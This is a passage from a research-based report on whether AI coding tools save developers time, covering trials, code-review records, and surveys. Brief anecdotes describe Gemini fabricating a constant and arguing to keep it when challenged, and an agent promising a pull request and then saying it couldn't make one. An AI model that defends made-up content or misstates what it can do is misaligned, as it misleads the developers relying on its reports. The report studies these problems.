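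ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers working alone found about half. If the two had found problems independently, a developer who started from ChatGPT's review and searched as well as one working alone would have ended up with about 71%. The actual figure was 50%. Developers may have searched less because they had a list in front of them, or ChatGPT may have found the same easy problems that people find anyway, so its list added little. Developers without help spread their comments over more of the code, while those given a review mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned, which suggests that reduced searching is at least part of the explanation.

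The complete review listed every planted problem, and developers kept nearly all of it, but to confirm it they still had to understand each comment and look at the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. The results therefore show no measurable time savings from the AI's comments, but they don't establish that the comments added 14 or 15 minutes.

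AI reviewers have improved since GPT-4, but they still leave a lot for people to find. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with the improvements that human reviewers had asked for. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the human reviewers' points. It also raised many others, of which about 40% were meaningful, but someone has to read the rest to dismiss them.

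In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark from November with 584 review tasks, the best systems caught about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A reviewer who judges this tool by its comments will probably come to trust it. If they also look mainly where it has commented, as developers did in the 2024 experiment, they will miss most of the defects it missed.

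No later experiment covered here repeats the 2024 comparison with a current model, so it isn't known whether better AI comments would save reviewers time or free them to search elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before seeing the AI's. They don't expect this to save time, but it would keep the developers' search independent.

### Pathologists under time pressure

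Reviewers often work in a hurry, but none of the software experiments above varied the time available. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) did so in a medical study, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit.

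The AI reduced the experts' average error. But in 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (about 7%), an expert who had placed an image on the right side of an important 25% threshold when working alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 cases the AI corrected an expert's mistake. The AI misled experts 19 times with a countdown and 19 times without one. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance.

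*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data more fully to look for anchoring. It modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. Without the countdown, the weights were 0.57 for the expert's estimate and 0.41 for the AI's. With it, they were 0.50 and 0.48, so experts relied more on the AI when hurried. More experienced experts relied on it less. The AI's estimate would get some weight even if the experts ignored it, because that estimate and a second look at the image both reflect the true figure.

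The 7% figure is a share of all assisted judgements, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. It would be higher as a share of the cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. But experts' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and some would have crossed the threshold on a second attempt even without AI. No group repeated the task without AI to show how many.

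The study shows that a wrong suggestion can probably displace an expert's correct judgement, and suggests that haste strengthens this effect. The rate doesn't transfer to debugging. The experts had already formed their own view of every image, whereas a developer who asks an AI first has no earlier diagnosis to fall back on. The experts also couldn't run anything to check who was right, while a developer often can, though perhaps not in the time available. A reviewer's time pressure usually comes from a queue of changes rather than a countdown on each one, and they may handle it by skipping some checks altogether.

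Rosbach and colleagues also note that researchers have mostly linked automation bias to multitasking, but have found it in single tasks too, possibly where the output is hard to verify. That difficulty may explain why people monitored so well in 1993 when monitoring was their only task, while programmers who also had only one task missed most silent defects. Noticing a malfunction on a display mainly requires looking at it, but to notice a refund error in plausible code, a reviewer also has to think of the right test.

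### What review time does and doesn't measure

In the agent experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the extra five minutes were not all spent checking. Even so, measuring only time would again count missed errors as time saved.

Longer reviews aren't necessarily better. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on average on the class-times task, and 11 of 12 missed the defect. They spent 6.1 minutes on the charges task, and nine of 12 fixed the defect. Checking the charges task took little time because the revealing test was fairly easy to think of and run. When reviews that missed a defect were short, it was mostly because people didn't make the necessary checks or made checks that couldn't have worked. Review times alone don't show whether a defect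 was easy to check for or wasn't properly checked.

The break-even formula needs refutation times from people who refuted something. For the incorrect assertions, the average time was about 110 seconds across everyone and 123 seconds among those who rejected them, so using the overall average would underestimate refutation time.

If a team's average review time falls from ten minutes to six after it switches to a new agent, the agent may be supplying better evidence, or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely. The team could find out by planting a few known errors, as these researchers did, and recording how many the reviewers catch and how long they take.

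## Randomised trials of AI coding tools and the time spent checking

The experiments described so far used small tasks, and in most of them the researchers knew where the errors were. To find out whether AI tools save time on real work, researchers have randomly allowed or disallowed AI while developers did their ordinary jobs. The results include the time spent checking wrong suggestions but don't separate it from the tools' other effects.

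### What a whole-task trial measures

Company records can't easily separate the effect of an AI tool from the circumstances in which developers choose to use it. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, had 43 weeks of data on 16,223 engineers at Microsoft. They still had to ask whether the weeks in which engineers relied heavily on Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, were just busy weeks in which they got more of everything done. If access to AI is assigned at random, busy weeks and enthusiastic developers should be about equally common with and without it.

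The drawback is that the trial produces a single net figure, the difference between the average times with and without AI, which can't separate the earlier model's hit rate from its confirmation and refutation times. In the earlier example of a one-hour job, with 3 minutes to ask and 10 to confirm, a tool that is right 22% of the time and whose errors take 25 minutes to refute brings the average to about 71 minutes. So does a tool that is right 39% of the time but whose errors take 45 minutes to refute. A trial would report a slowdown of nearly 20% for both, and readers couldn't tell from that figure which tool produced the near misses.

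### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial found a slowdown of about that size. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

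Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

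The developers reported their own active working time, including any changes they made after a colleague reviewed the code. They didn't count the days spent waiting for a review, and nobody timed the reviewers. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers fitted the equation

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The percentage effect of AI is then e^β − 1. It came to 19% more time, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more. Without the adjustment the difference was 34%, because the tasks with AI had happened to be slightly harder. The lengths of the screen recordings gave almost the same result as the developers' own reports.

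The trial provides little evidence about the tools of late 2026, since developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. It is still useful here because METR recorded how the developers spent their time.

### Where the extra time went

METR had people label the screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 74, covering 84 hours. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. The average recording lasted 68 minutes, so that is roughly six minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and three of waiting per task. Developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time than without AI, but they spent less of their time writing code and looking for information.

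Reviewing alone can't explain the slowdown. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing and cleaning takes 9% of the 119 minutes, or just under 11, so the task would still take 108 minutes without it. Waiting takes about another five. The added activities must total more than 19 minutes, because they also offset the time saved on coding and searching. Prompting and idle time presumably make up much of the rest.

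This calculation assumes that the labelled recordings are typical, but they probably aren't, because the labellers started with the shorter ones. Newman (2025) reports in *Not So Fast*, an analysis written with help from the researchers, that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the labelled set. A long false lead makes a recording long, so the sample may well leave out the worst false leads.

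Even for typical tasks, the 9% doesn't measure the time lost to wrong debugging hypotheses. It includes time spent reading correct output and tidying up code the developer kept. It leaves out time spent running tests on the AI's code, which the labellers counted as testing, and writing prompts that led to useless answers. It also covers all kinds of tasks. Developers labelled each one as a bug fix, new feature, exploration or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), but the paper doesn't give separate results for bug fixes.

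### Rejected suggestions

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions that Cursor generated. According to Newman, this count covers automatic completions as well as the agent's edits. A developer can reject an unwanted completion at a glance, but an agent's edit may take many minutes to check, and one task can involve dozens of suggestions of both kinds. The acceptance rate is therefore not a suitable hit rate for the break-even formula. Using 44% would put the tool above the 37% threshold in the one-hour example, which implies that it should have saved time.

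An accepted suggestion wasn't necessarily right. All the developers said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line.

When developers rejected a suggestion, they either tried another prompt or gave up and undid the changes. One developer reported spending at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting everything and doing the work by hand. Another found that the AI had made strange changes in unrelated parts of the code, which took time to find and remove.

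A third participant maintains a project that reproduces web standards in code, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to add a newer kind of stylesheet rule. Gemini's code included a numbered constant for the rule. Older rules have such constants, but the standard doesn't define one for this rule. Gemini had made up both the name and the number. When the developer objected, Gemini produced further arguments for keeping it. The constant was a near miss, like a plausible but wrong diagnosis, because it matched the pattern of the existing code, although the task was to add a feature rather than diagnose a bug. A reviewer who didn't know the standard would have had to look it up.

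This developer knew the standard well, just as most participants knew their projects well. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers said they had a lot of experience with, and on tasks they said they could do without looking things up. As in the Eiffel experiment, experts had less time to save. They can probably refute some wrong suggestions faster, but apparently not fast enough to make up for this.

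### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Suppose a task took a developer 71 minutes with AI and would have taken 60 without it. A developer who believed that AI had saved 20% would estimate the time without it at about 89 minutes.

This error helps explain how a slowdown was possible. The developers could choose not to use AI on any task, so if they had recognised when it was wasting their time, they could have stopped and lost very little. Some may have knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier. A few said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. But developers who knew they were working more slowly wouldn't have reported a 20% time saving.

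Developers were better at judging which tasks suited AI than at judging whether it helped overall. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings (a third or more), and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. So a developer's feeling that AI will help more with one bug than with another is some evidence that it will, but their feeling that it saves time on average is much weaker evidence. This is a reason to treat surveys about time savings with caution.

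### The February 2026 update

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks are missing.

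Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more people. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 hours without it.

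A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour unaided. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial measures a saving of 10%, but the saving across all ten is 28%.

For this reason METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its figures show. The argument assumes only that developers can tell the tasks AI helps with more from those it helps with less. The first trial found that they could, although it also showed how wrong their estimates of time saved can be. METR therefore seems right that its figures are too low, though we can't tell from the data by how much.

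Developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, looking only at finished tasks would make working without AI seem faster than it is.

Running agents in parallel makes it hard to define the time spent on each task. Suppose a developer sets two agents to work on two tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and finishes both after 70 minutes of switching between them. If they report 70 minutes for each task, AI appears to have slowed them down by 17%, although they did two hours' work in 70 minutes. Some participants told METR that they had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

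### Estimating time from transcripts

Trials are becoming harder to run as fewer people are willing to work without AI, so METR also tried to estimate time savings from records of ordinary work. It used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent.

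The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once, more than two on average. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose tasks that suit AI and do some work they would otherwise have skipped. The language model also usually gave longer estimates than people did in METR's comparison of 34 examples.

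The method sensibly counts a failed task as zero minutes of work produced while still counting the person's time on it. But METR measured that time by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. If a developer spends 25 minutes in a debugger disproving the agent's diagnosis without sending the agent a message, most of that time is not counted. The language model also tended to classify a task as successful when someone left a session without complaining. A developer might leave because they had accepted a wrong diagnosis or had quietly given up on it, and either could count as time saved.

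### Time saved and tasks completed

Other field experiments have found clear gains, but on a different measure, the number of tasks completed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, presented three company experiments that gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot and followed them for up to fourteen months. The published version, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, covers 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Pooling the experiments, it estimates that developers who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 46%. Results from the individual experiments were noisy and varied.

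| Trial | What chance decided | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Whether AI was allowed on each task | Author's working time | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | Whether AI was allowed on each task | Author's working time | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | Whether AI was allowed on each task | Author's working time | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
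| Three company experiments | Which developers got Copilot | Tasks completed | 26% more tasks (about 6% to 46% more) |

If people worked the same hours on tasks of the same size, completing 26% more tasks would mean spending about 21% less time on each. But task size may change, because AI can lead developers to split their work into smaller pull requests or write longer code that does the same thing, as Becker and colleagues point out. In METR's trials, developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so such changes are much less likely to affect the result.

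Counting tasks can also make mistakes look like productivity. Suppose a developer accepts a wrong diagnosis, merges a fix for it, and later merges another fix for the real cause. The count of merged pull requests goes up by two for one bug. If the developer had spent an hour refuting the diagnosis and then fixed the bug properly, the count would have gone up by one. Measuring the developer's time also misses wrong diagnoses that get merged, but it includes the full hour spent refuting one.

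The difference in measures may not explain the whole gap. The companies' developers had a wider range of experience, and the less experienced ones gained more. The companies' tool also worked differently, mainly suggesting completions as people typed, and developers can usually dismiss a wrong completion quickly.

Checking was easy in some earlier laboratory trials too. In one that Becker and colleagues mention, people with an AI assistant built a simple web server 56% faster. Participants could see the automatic tests that their program had to pass, so they could find out almost at once whether a suggestion worked, which is often not possible in real debugging.

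Gains in output may also be smaller by the time they reach users. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) summarises a 2026 study by Demirer and colleagues, which found that AI tools were associated with larger increases in commits (saved changes to the code) than in projects or releases. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and many things besides checking could delay a release. But somebody has to review the extra changes, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that reviewers at one company were each handling about twice as many pull requests as before. None of the trials in the table included this review time in its measurements.

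### What the clock leaves out

Checking can also take longer later if developers don't understand the code they accepted. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested this kind of understanding in *(Im)Paired Programming*, a randomised experiment from July 2026. They had 54 computer science students build a web game based on noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly. Others had a chatbot that gave only general help and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

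Students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but they did substantially worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. In a further task, everyone had to add features to their game using only the chatbot. The agent group started with better programs but did not do much better. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse.

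A trial that timed only the first task would have recorded a clear gain for the agent. The lost understanding would matter when the code failed, because the developer would have to rebuild the context before judging a diagnosis, even though the code was nominally their own.

Students who pasted in the instructions as prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. They may have cared less about the task, since the researchers didn't assign these habits at random. The experiment had no group without AI, so it compares two ways of using it. The students added features rather than diagnosing faults, so the experiment didn't measure how much extra time they would have needed to reject a wrong explanation of a bug.

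## What code-review records show about the load on reviewers

None of the trials timed the colleagues who reviewed the finished code. Records of ordinary work can partly fill this gap, because review tools store every comment, approval and merge with its date. These records cover far more reviews than any experiment could, and many of the reviewers never chose to use AI. But they contain only traces of checking, such as comments and delays, not the minutes people spent on it.

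### AI-written changes at one large company

The largest study, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, August 2026), followed 3.52 million code changes over the year to April 2026. The paper comes from Google but describes the company only as a large enterprise.

The company's programming tools recorded the source of each changed byte as developers worked. Bytes from completions, chatbots and agents counted as AI-generated. Recording the source this way is more reliable than guessing it from the finished code, though some ambiguity remains where a developer edits the AI's text. The AI share of code in the main languages rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026.

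The comparison of reviews covers only C++ changes. AI-generated changes received 1.92 times as many blocking threads (feedback the author must resolve before submitting the change) as human-written ones, and 1.39 times as many comments in total. They also went through 1.24 times as many rounds of review and took 1.19 times as long to merge.

The paper calls these ratios unadjusted, and the median AI-generated change was 89 lines long, while the median human one was 33. If comments had grown in proportion to length, AI-generated changes would have drawn about 2.7 times as many as human ones, rather than 1.39 times. Reviewers therefore seem to have commented less on each line of AI code, although a calculation from medians is only rough. Each line may have had fewer problems, or reviewers may have read long changes less closely. The same doubt applies to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks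 from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub and treats a fall in human comments per thousand lines as a sign of reduced attention.

Differences other than length could also produce more comments. AI-generated changes contained more new code, which invites questions about design that a small repair doesn't. Developers may also turn to AI when they work in unfamiliar parts of the code, or inexperienced developers may use it more, and reviewers would probably have more to say in both cases even without AI. The AI share more than doubled during the year, so AI-generated changes are concentrated in the later months. If reviewers became stricter over the year for some other reason, that would look like an effect of AI.

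The paper counts the blocking threads without sorting them by subject, but it does sort the warnings from automatic code checkers. One of the two categories with the largest excesses in AI-generated code consists almost entirely of warnings about header files, which declare what other parts of a C++ program can use. If reviewers' comments were similar, much of the extra work was tidying up and little was refuting wrong ideas about bugs.

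### Comparing similar changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* makes a fairer comparison, between changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusted for size. At the one software company it covers, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The 9% is much less than Google's 39%, though the companies and their ways of labelling AI code also differ. The comparison still can't account for developers giving AI different tasks from the ones they do themselves. By the end of the study, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried its AI label, so those without it may have been unusual.

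Results from open-source projects are mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from agents drew more comments than human ones but merged sooner, with negligible effect sizes. In the study of 224 organisations, AI pull requests were less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few highly active contributors caused it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies conflict even on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones.

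The extra discussion per change is therefore probably modest on average, and the number of changes may matter more. At the company with the 9% figure, where the load on each reviewer doubled, a growing share of human reviews were approvals with no comment. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) and fixes after merging stayed flat, which is some evidence that the approvals were sound, unless the errors take longer to appear.

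More changes can also mean longer waits, as in the earlier queue calculation. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that code changes at Meta have grown in number and size, and that reviewers get to a smaller share of them within 24 hours. The paper describes an automatic reviewer that Meta built, so Meta had an interest in stressing the shortage of human reviewers.

### When an AI tool writes the comments

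AI also adds to the load when it does the reviewing, because somebody has to read its comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, December 2024), an early industrial study, examined a GPT-4-based reviewing tool at the home-appliance maker Beko, where some of the researchers worked. The study analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 from after Beko adopted the tool.

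The tool left 3.65 comments on an average pull request, while human reviewers left 0.28. Authors had to label each comment before they could merge. Among 1,408 comments with usable labels, they marked 73.8% as resolved. They marked the other 26.2% as "won't fix", meaning the comment was faulty or impossible to implement, or "closed", meaning they had not acted on it for some other reason. At those rates, the author of an average pull request had to consider about one comment that they then did not act on.

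| Beko project | Average time to close, before the tool | After | Human comments per pull request, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| AI products | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The average time to close a pull request rose by about two and a half hours, but it halved in one of the three projects. The study had no comparison group without the tool, and much of the data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. The longer times also include any time spent fixing real problems the tool had found. The clearest result is that human comments did not fall significantly overall, so there is little sign that the tool reduced reviewers' work.

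### Why an ignored comment isn't always wrong

Beko's 26.2% does not measure the tool's error rate, because developers can leave a comment unresolved for other reasons. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) read 470 discussions of comments that three AI agents had left on open-source pull requests and nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of these, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it. In 112, the developer replied that the code was meant to work that way. The comment was incorrect in only 67. In most of the others, the developer disagreed, postponed the change, passed it to someone else or wanted to discuss it further.

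A review comment can describe a program's behaviour accurately but waste the developer's time by treating intended behaviour as a fault. In one case, an agent pointed out that an alert was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that the delay was intended. To reject such a comment, the developer has to know what the program is for. These discussions are a small and possibly untypical sample, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received any reply.

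Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a stricter measure, whether the code a reviewer suggested ended up in the project. Projects adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. The researchers then examined 383 unused AI suggestions that had received replies. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect, and for another 24.0% the developer had applied a different fix. Many in the second group presumably identified the problem correctly but proposed a wrong or inferior solution.

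Cynthia and colleagues found that developers had resolved 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot. This figure may be so much higher than 16.6% because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without using the suggested code, and because the two studies covered different tools and projects. Neither percentage is the kind of hit rate used in the break-even formula.

Zhong and colleagues also found that conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code than human-written code. Some of the added comments came from the agents. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent said it would create one, but when the reviewer later asked where it was, the agent said it couldn't create pull requests.

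### GitHub's Copilot reviewer

A before-and-after comparison like Beko's can't separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed. Xu, Medappa and Tunc tried to solve this problem in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (November 2026), a study of the Copilot reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025. They compared 689 open-source maintainers who began to get Copilot reviews with 1,902 who got none during the study.

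Maintainers started getting Copilot reviews in different months, so the researchers used a method called staggered difference-in-differences. For each group that started in the same month, they measured how much activity changed afterwards and subtracted the change over the same period among maintainers who hadn't started yet. The difference is the effect of Copilot if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

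By this estimate, maintainers with Copilot reviewed about 10% more pull requests and had about 14% more review comments on each one. If the 14% figure includes Copilot's own comments, some of that increase is automatic. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising.

The assumption about trends is doubtful here because projects choose when to use Copilot. A project preparing a big release might turn it on just as more work arrives. The study also dates each maintainer's start from the first pull request that Copilot reviewed, which is more likely to occur in a busy month. That alone could produce a jump in the first month. The study leaves out that first pull request for each maintainer but still counts the others from the same busy month.

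A separate analysis looked at how quickly projects merged pull requests. At any given moment, a pull request from a person was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, and one from a bot was about 21% less likely. Both comparisons were with all pull requests that Copilot hadn't reviewed, whether people or bots had written them. Bots' pull requests may generally take longer to merge, which could explain part of the result for bots. Isolating Copilot's effect would require comparing bots' pull requests with and without its review.

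Most of the bots in the study follow fixed rules, and AI agents submitted only 1.7% of the pull requests. The study counted AI-written code as a person's if a developer submitted it from their own account. So it doesn't show that AI-written changes take longer to review.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

The experiment on silent defects was too short to show whether reviewers grow complacent over months. Two papers with the same lead author looked for this in records of 11,429 reviews by 400 people from January to July 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub.

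*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6% between the first and second half of each person's reviews. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median review delay rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which probably reflects longer queues more than slower reading.

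Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, meaning that reviewers looked less closely after many good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more often but inspected the code just as thoroughly. Their evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Reviewers mostly comment when they want something changed, so a careful reviewer who finds fewer problems will both approve more and comment less. Better code would therefore produce the same correlation as less careful reading, and the researchers did not measure code quality. They found that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But people also learn which tasks to give an agent and how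 to instruct it, which could improve the code they review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests were directions to the agent, so some reviewers were also supervising the work.

The second paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), looked for habituation in the wording of about 10,000 comments. It measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked for action. None of these changed significantly as reviewers gained experience.

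They then used sentence embeddings, which represent each comment as a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings are close together. On average, a reviewer's later comments were further from their earlier ones than when the comments were shuffled at random. However, the comments did not become more alike, and different reviewers drifted in different directions. We should also expect some drift from a reviewer who hasn't changed, because comments written around the same time often concern the same piece of work, and shuffling breaks up that pattern.

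Finally, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell whether five comments came from the later half of a reviewer's work. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "later". The network was trained to detect late comments, not careless ones. The paper therefore shows that reviewers approved more and wrote about somewhat different things, but not that they reviewed worse or that their wording became more uniform. Testing whether they reviewed worse would require counting the defects they let through.

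### Work that leaves no record

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that 61% of agents' pull requests to popular projects had no recorded review. It notes that maintainers may have inspected some of them without commenting. A pull request closed without comment leaves the same record whether the maintainer read it for half an hour or only glanced at it.

Most abandoned hypotheses never become a pull request. In METR's first trial, one developer lost an hour or more before undoing the AI's work, and a colleague would have seen no sign of that time. Review records therefore leave out much of the time that developers spend refuting wrong hypotheses. The wrong hypotheses that reach a colleague are mostly ones the developer failed to refute, so they are probably harder to spot than average.

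Code-review records often don't show clearly why a proposed fix was rejected. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects had closed 46% of 3,225 bug fixes from four AI agents without merging them. The researchers read 306 of the rejected fixes. They classed 17 as incorrect and 53 as closed for inactivity, and could find no clear reason for 151 of the rejections.

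If only those 17 were wrong, projects rejected about 3% of all the agents' fixes for being incorrect. If the 151 unexplained ones were wrong too, the figure is about 25%. That range is too wide to show reliably how often the agents were wrong, and it excludes incorrect fixes that reviewers approved.

Reverts reveal some of the bad changes that reviewers approved. At Google, AI-generated changes were about 10% less likely to be reverted than human ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because people revert a change only after they notice a problem and trace it to that change, so reverts mainly reflect failures that appear quickly. Tran and colleagues at Google also found no clear relationship between how long reviews took, or how many rounds they had, and how much inefficient AI-generated code they let through.

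The nightly import from the first section would leave a misleadingly good review record. A colleague approves the larger connection pool within minutes, and nobody comments on the change or reverts it. When the import fails again months later, someone fixes it in a new pull request. Unless somebody links the two pull requests, the first still counts as a successful AI fix.

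## What developers and maintainers report

Much of the checking leaves no record, so researchers and companies have also surveyed the people who do it. The surveys cover far more people than the experiments, but the answers depend on what developers noticed and remember.

### "Almost right" answers

The best-known figure comes from the annual developer survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow (2025) asked developers which problems or frustrations they had encountered when using AI tools, and let them select multiple answers. Of the 31,476 who answered, 66% selected "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", 45.2% selected that debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming, and only 4% said they had had no problems. Because 23.5% said they don't use AI tools regularly, the share of regular users who selected "almost right" may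 have been as high as 86%.

Most of the almost-right solutions were probably code rather than diagnoses. The 45.2% figure is about faults in code that an AI wrote, not an AI's explanations of faults in existing programs. It is also unclear what the debugging takes longer than.

Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 responses, about 37% fewer than the year before. Its overview of the results has no matching figure for almost-right answers, so the closest comparison is trust. Stack Overflow calculates that the share of developers with some trust in AI output rose from 31% to more than 87%, but most of that rise probably comes from a change in the answer options. In 2025, people rated their trust in the accuracy of AI output from high trust to high distrust. In 2026, the options came with conditions, and the most popular, chosen by 48.0% of 14,304 people, was "I trust it when I can easily verify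 the output". A developer who believes a diagnosis only after checking it could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and still be counted in the 87% in 2026. Only 6.6% said they trusted AI for many tasks including important decisions.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 61% of the developers surveyed use AI for debugging, but only 20% use it for deploying, operating or troubleshooting production systems. The nightly import would belong to the second group. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an article by a training firm, adds that 73% rated AI useful or very useful for debugging and refactoring. This is compatible with the 66% from the year before, because a tool can often be wrong and still save time if its wrong answers are quick to refute. However, Our World in Data notes that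 frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so neither year's respondents are a random sample of developers.

Developers who don't fully trust AI-generated code don't always check it. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports that 96% of the more than 1,100 developers surveyed did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it benefits from a result like this.

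InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes an Atlassian survey, one of the few surveys that collect estimates in hours. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. The real savings probably did not shrink that much while the tools improved. Developers may have become more realistic, or they may no longer remember how long their work used to take.

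### Who pays for the review

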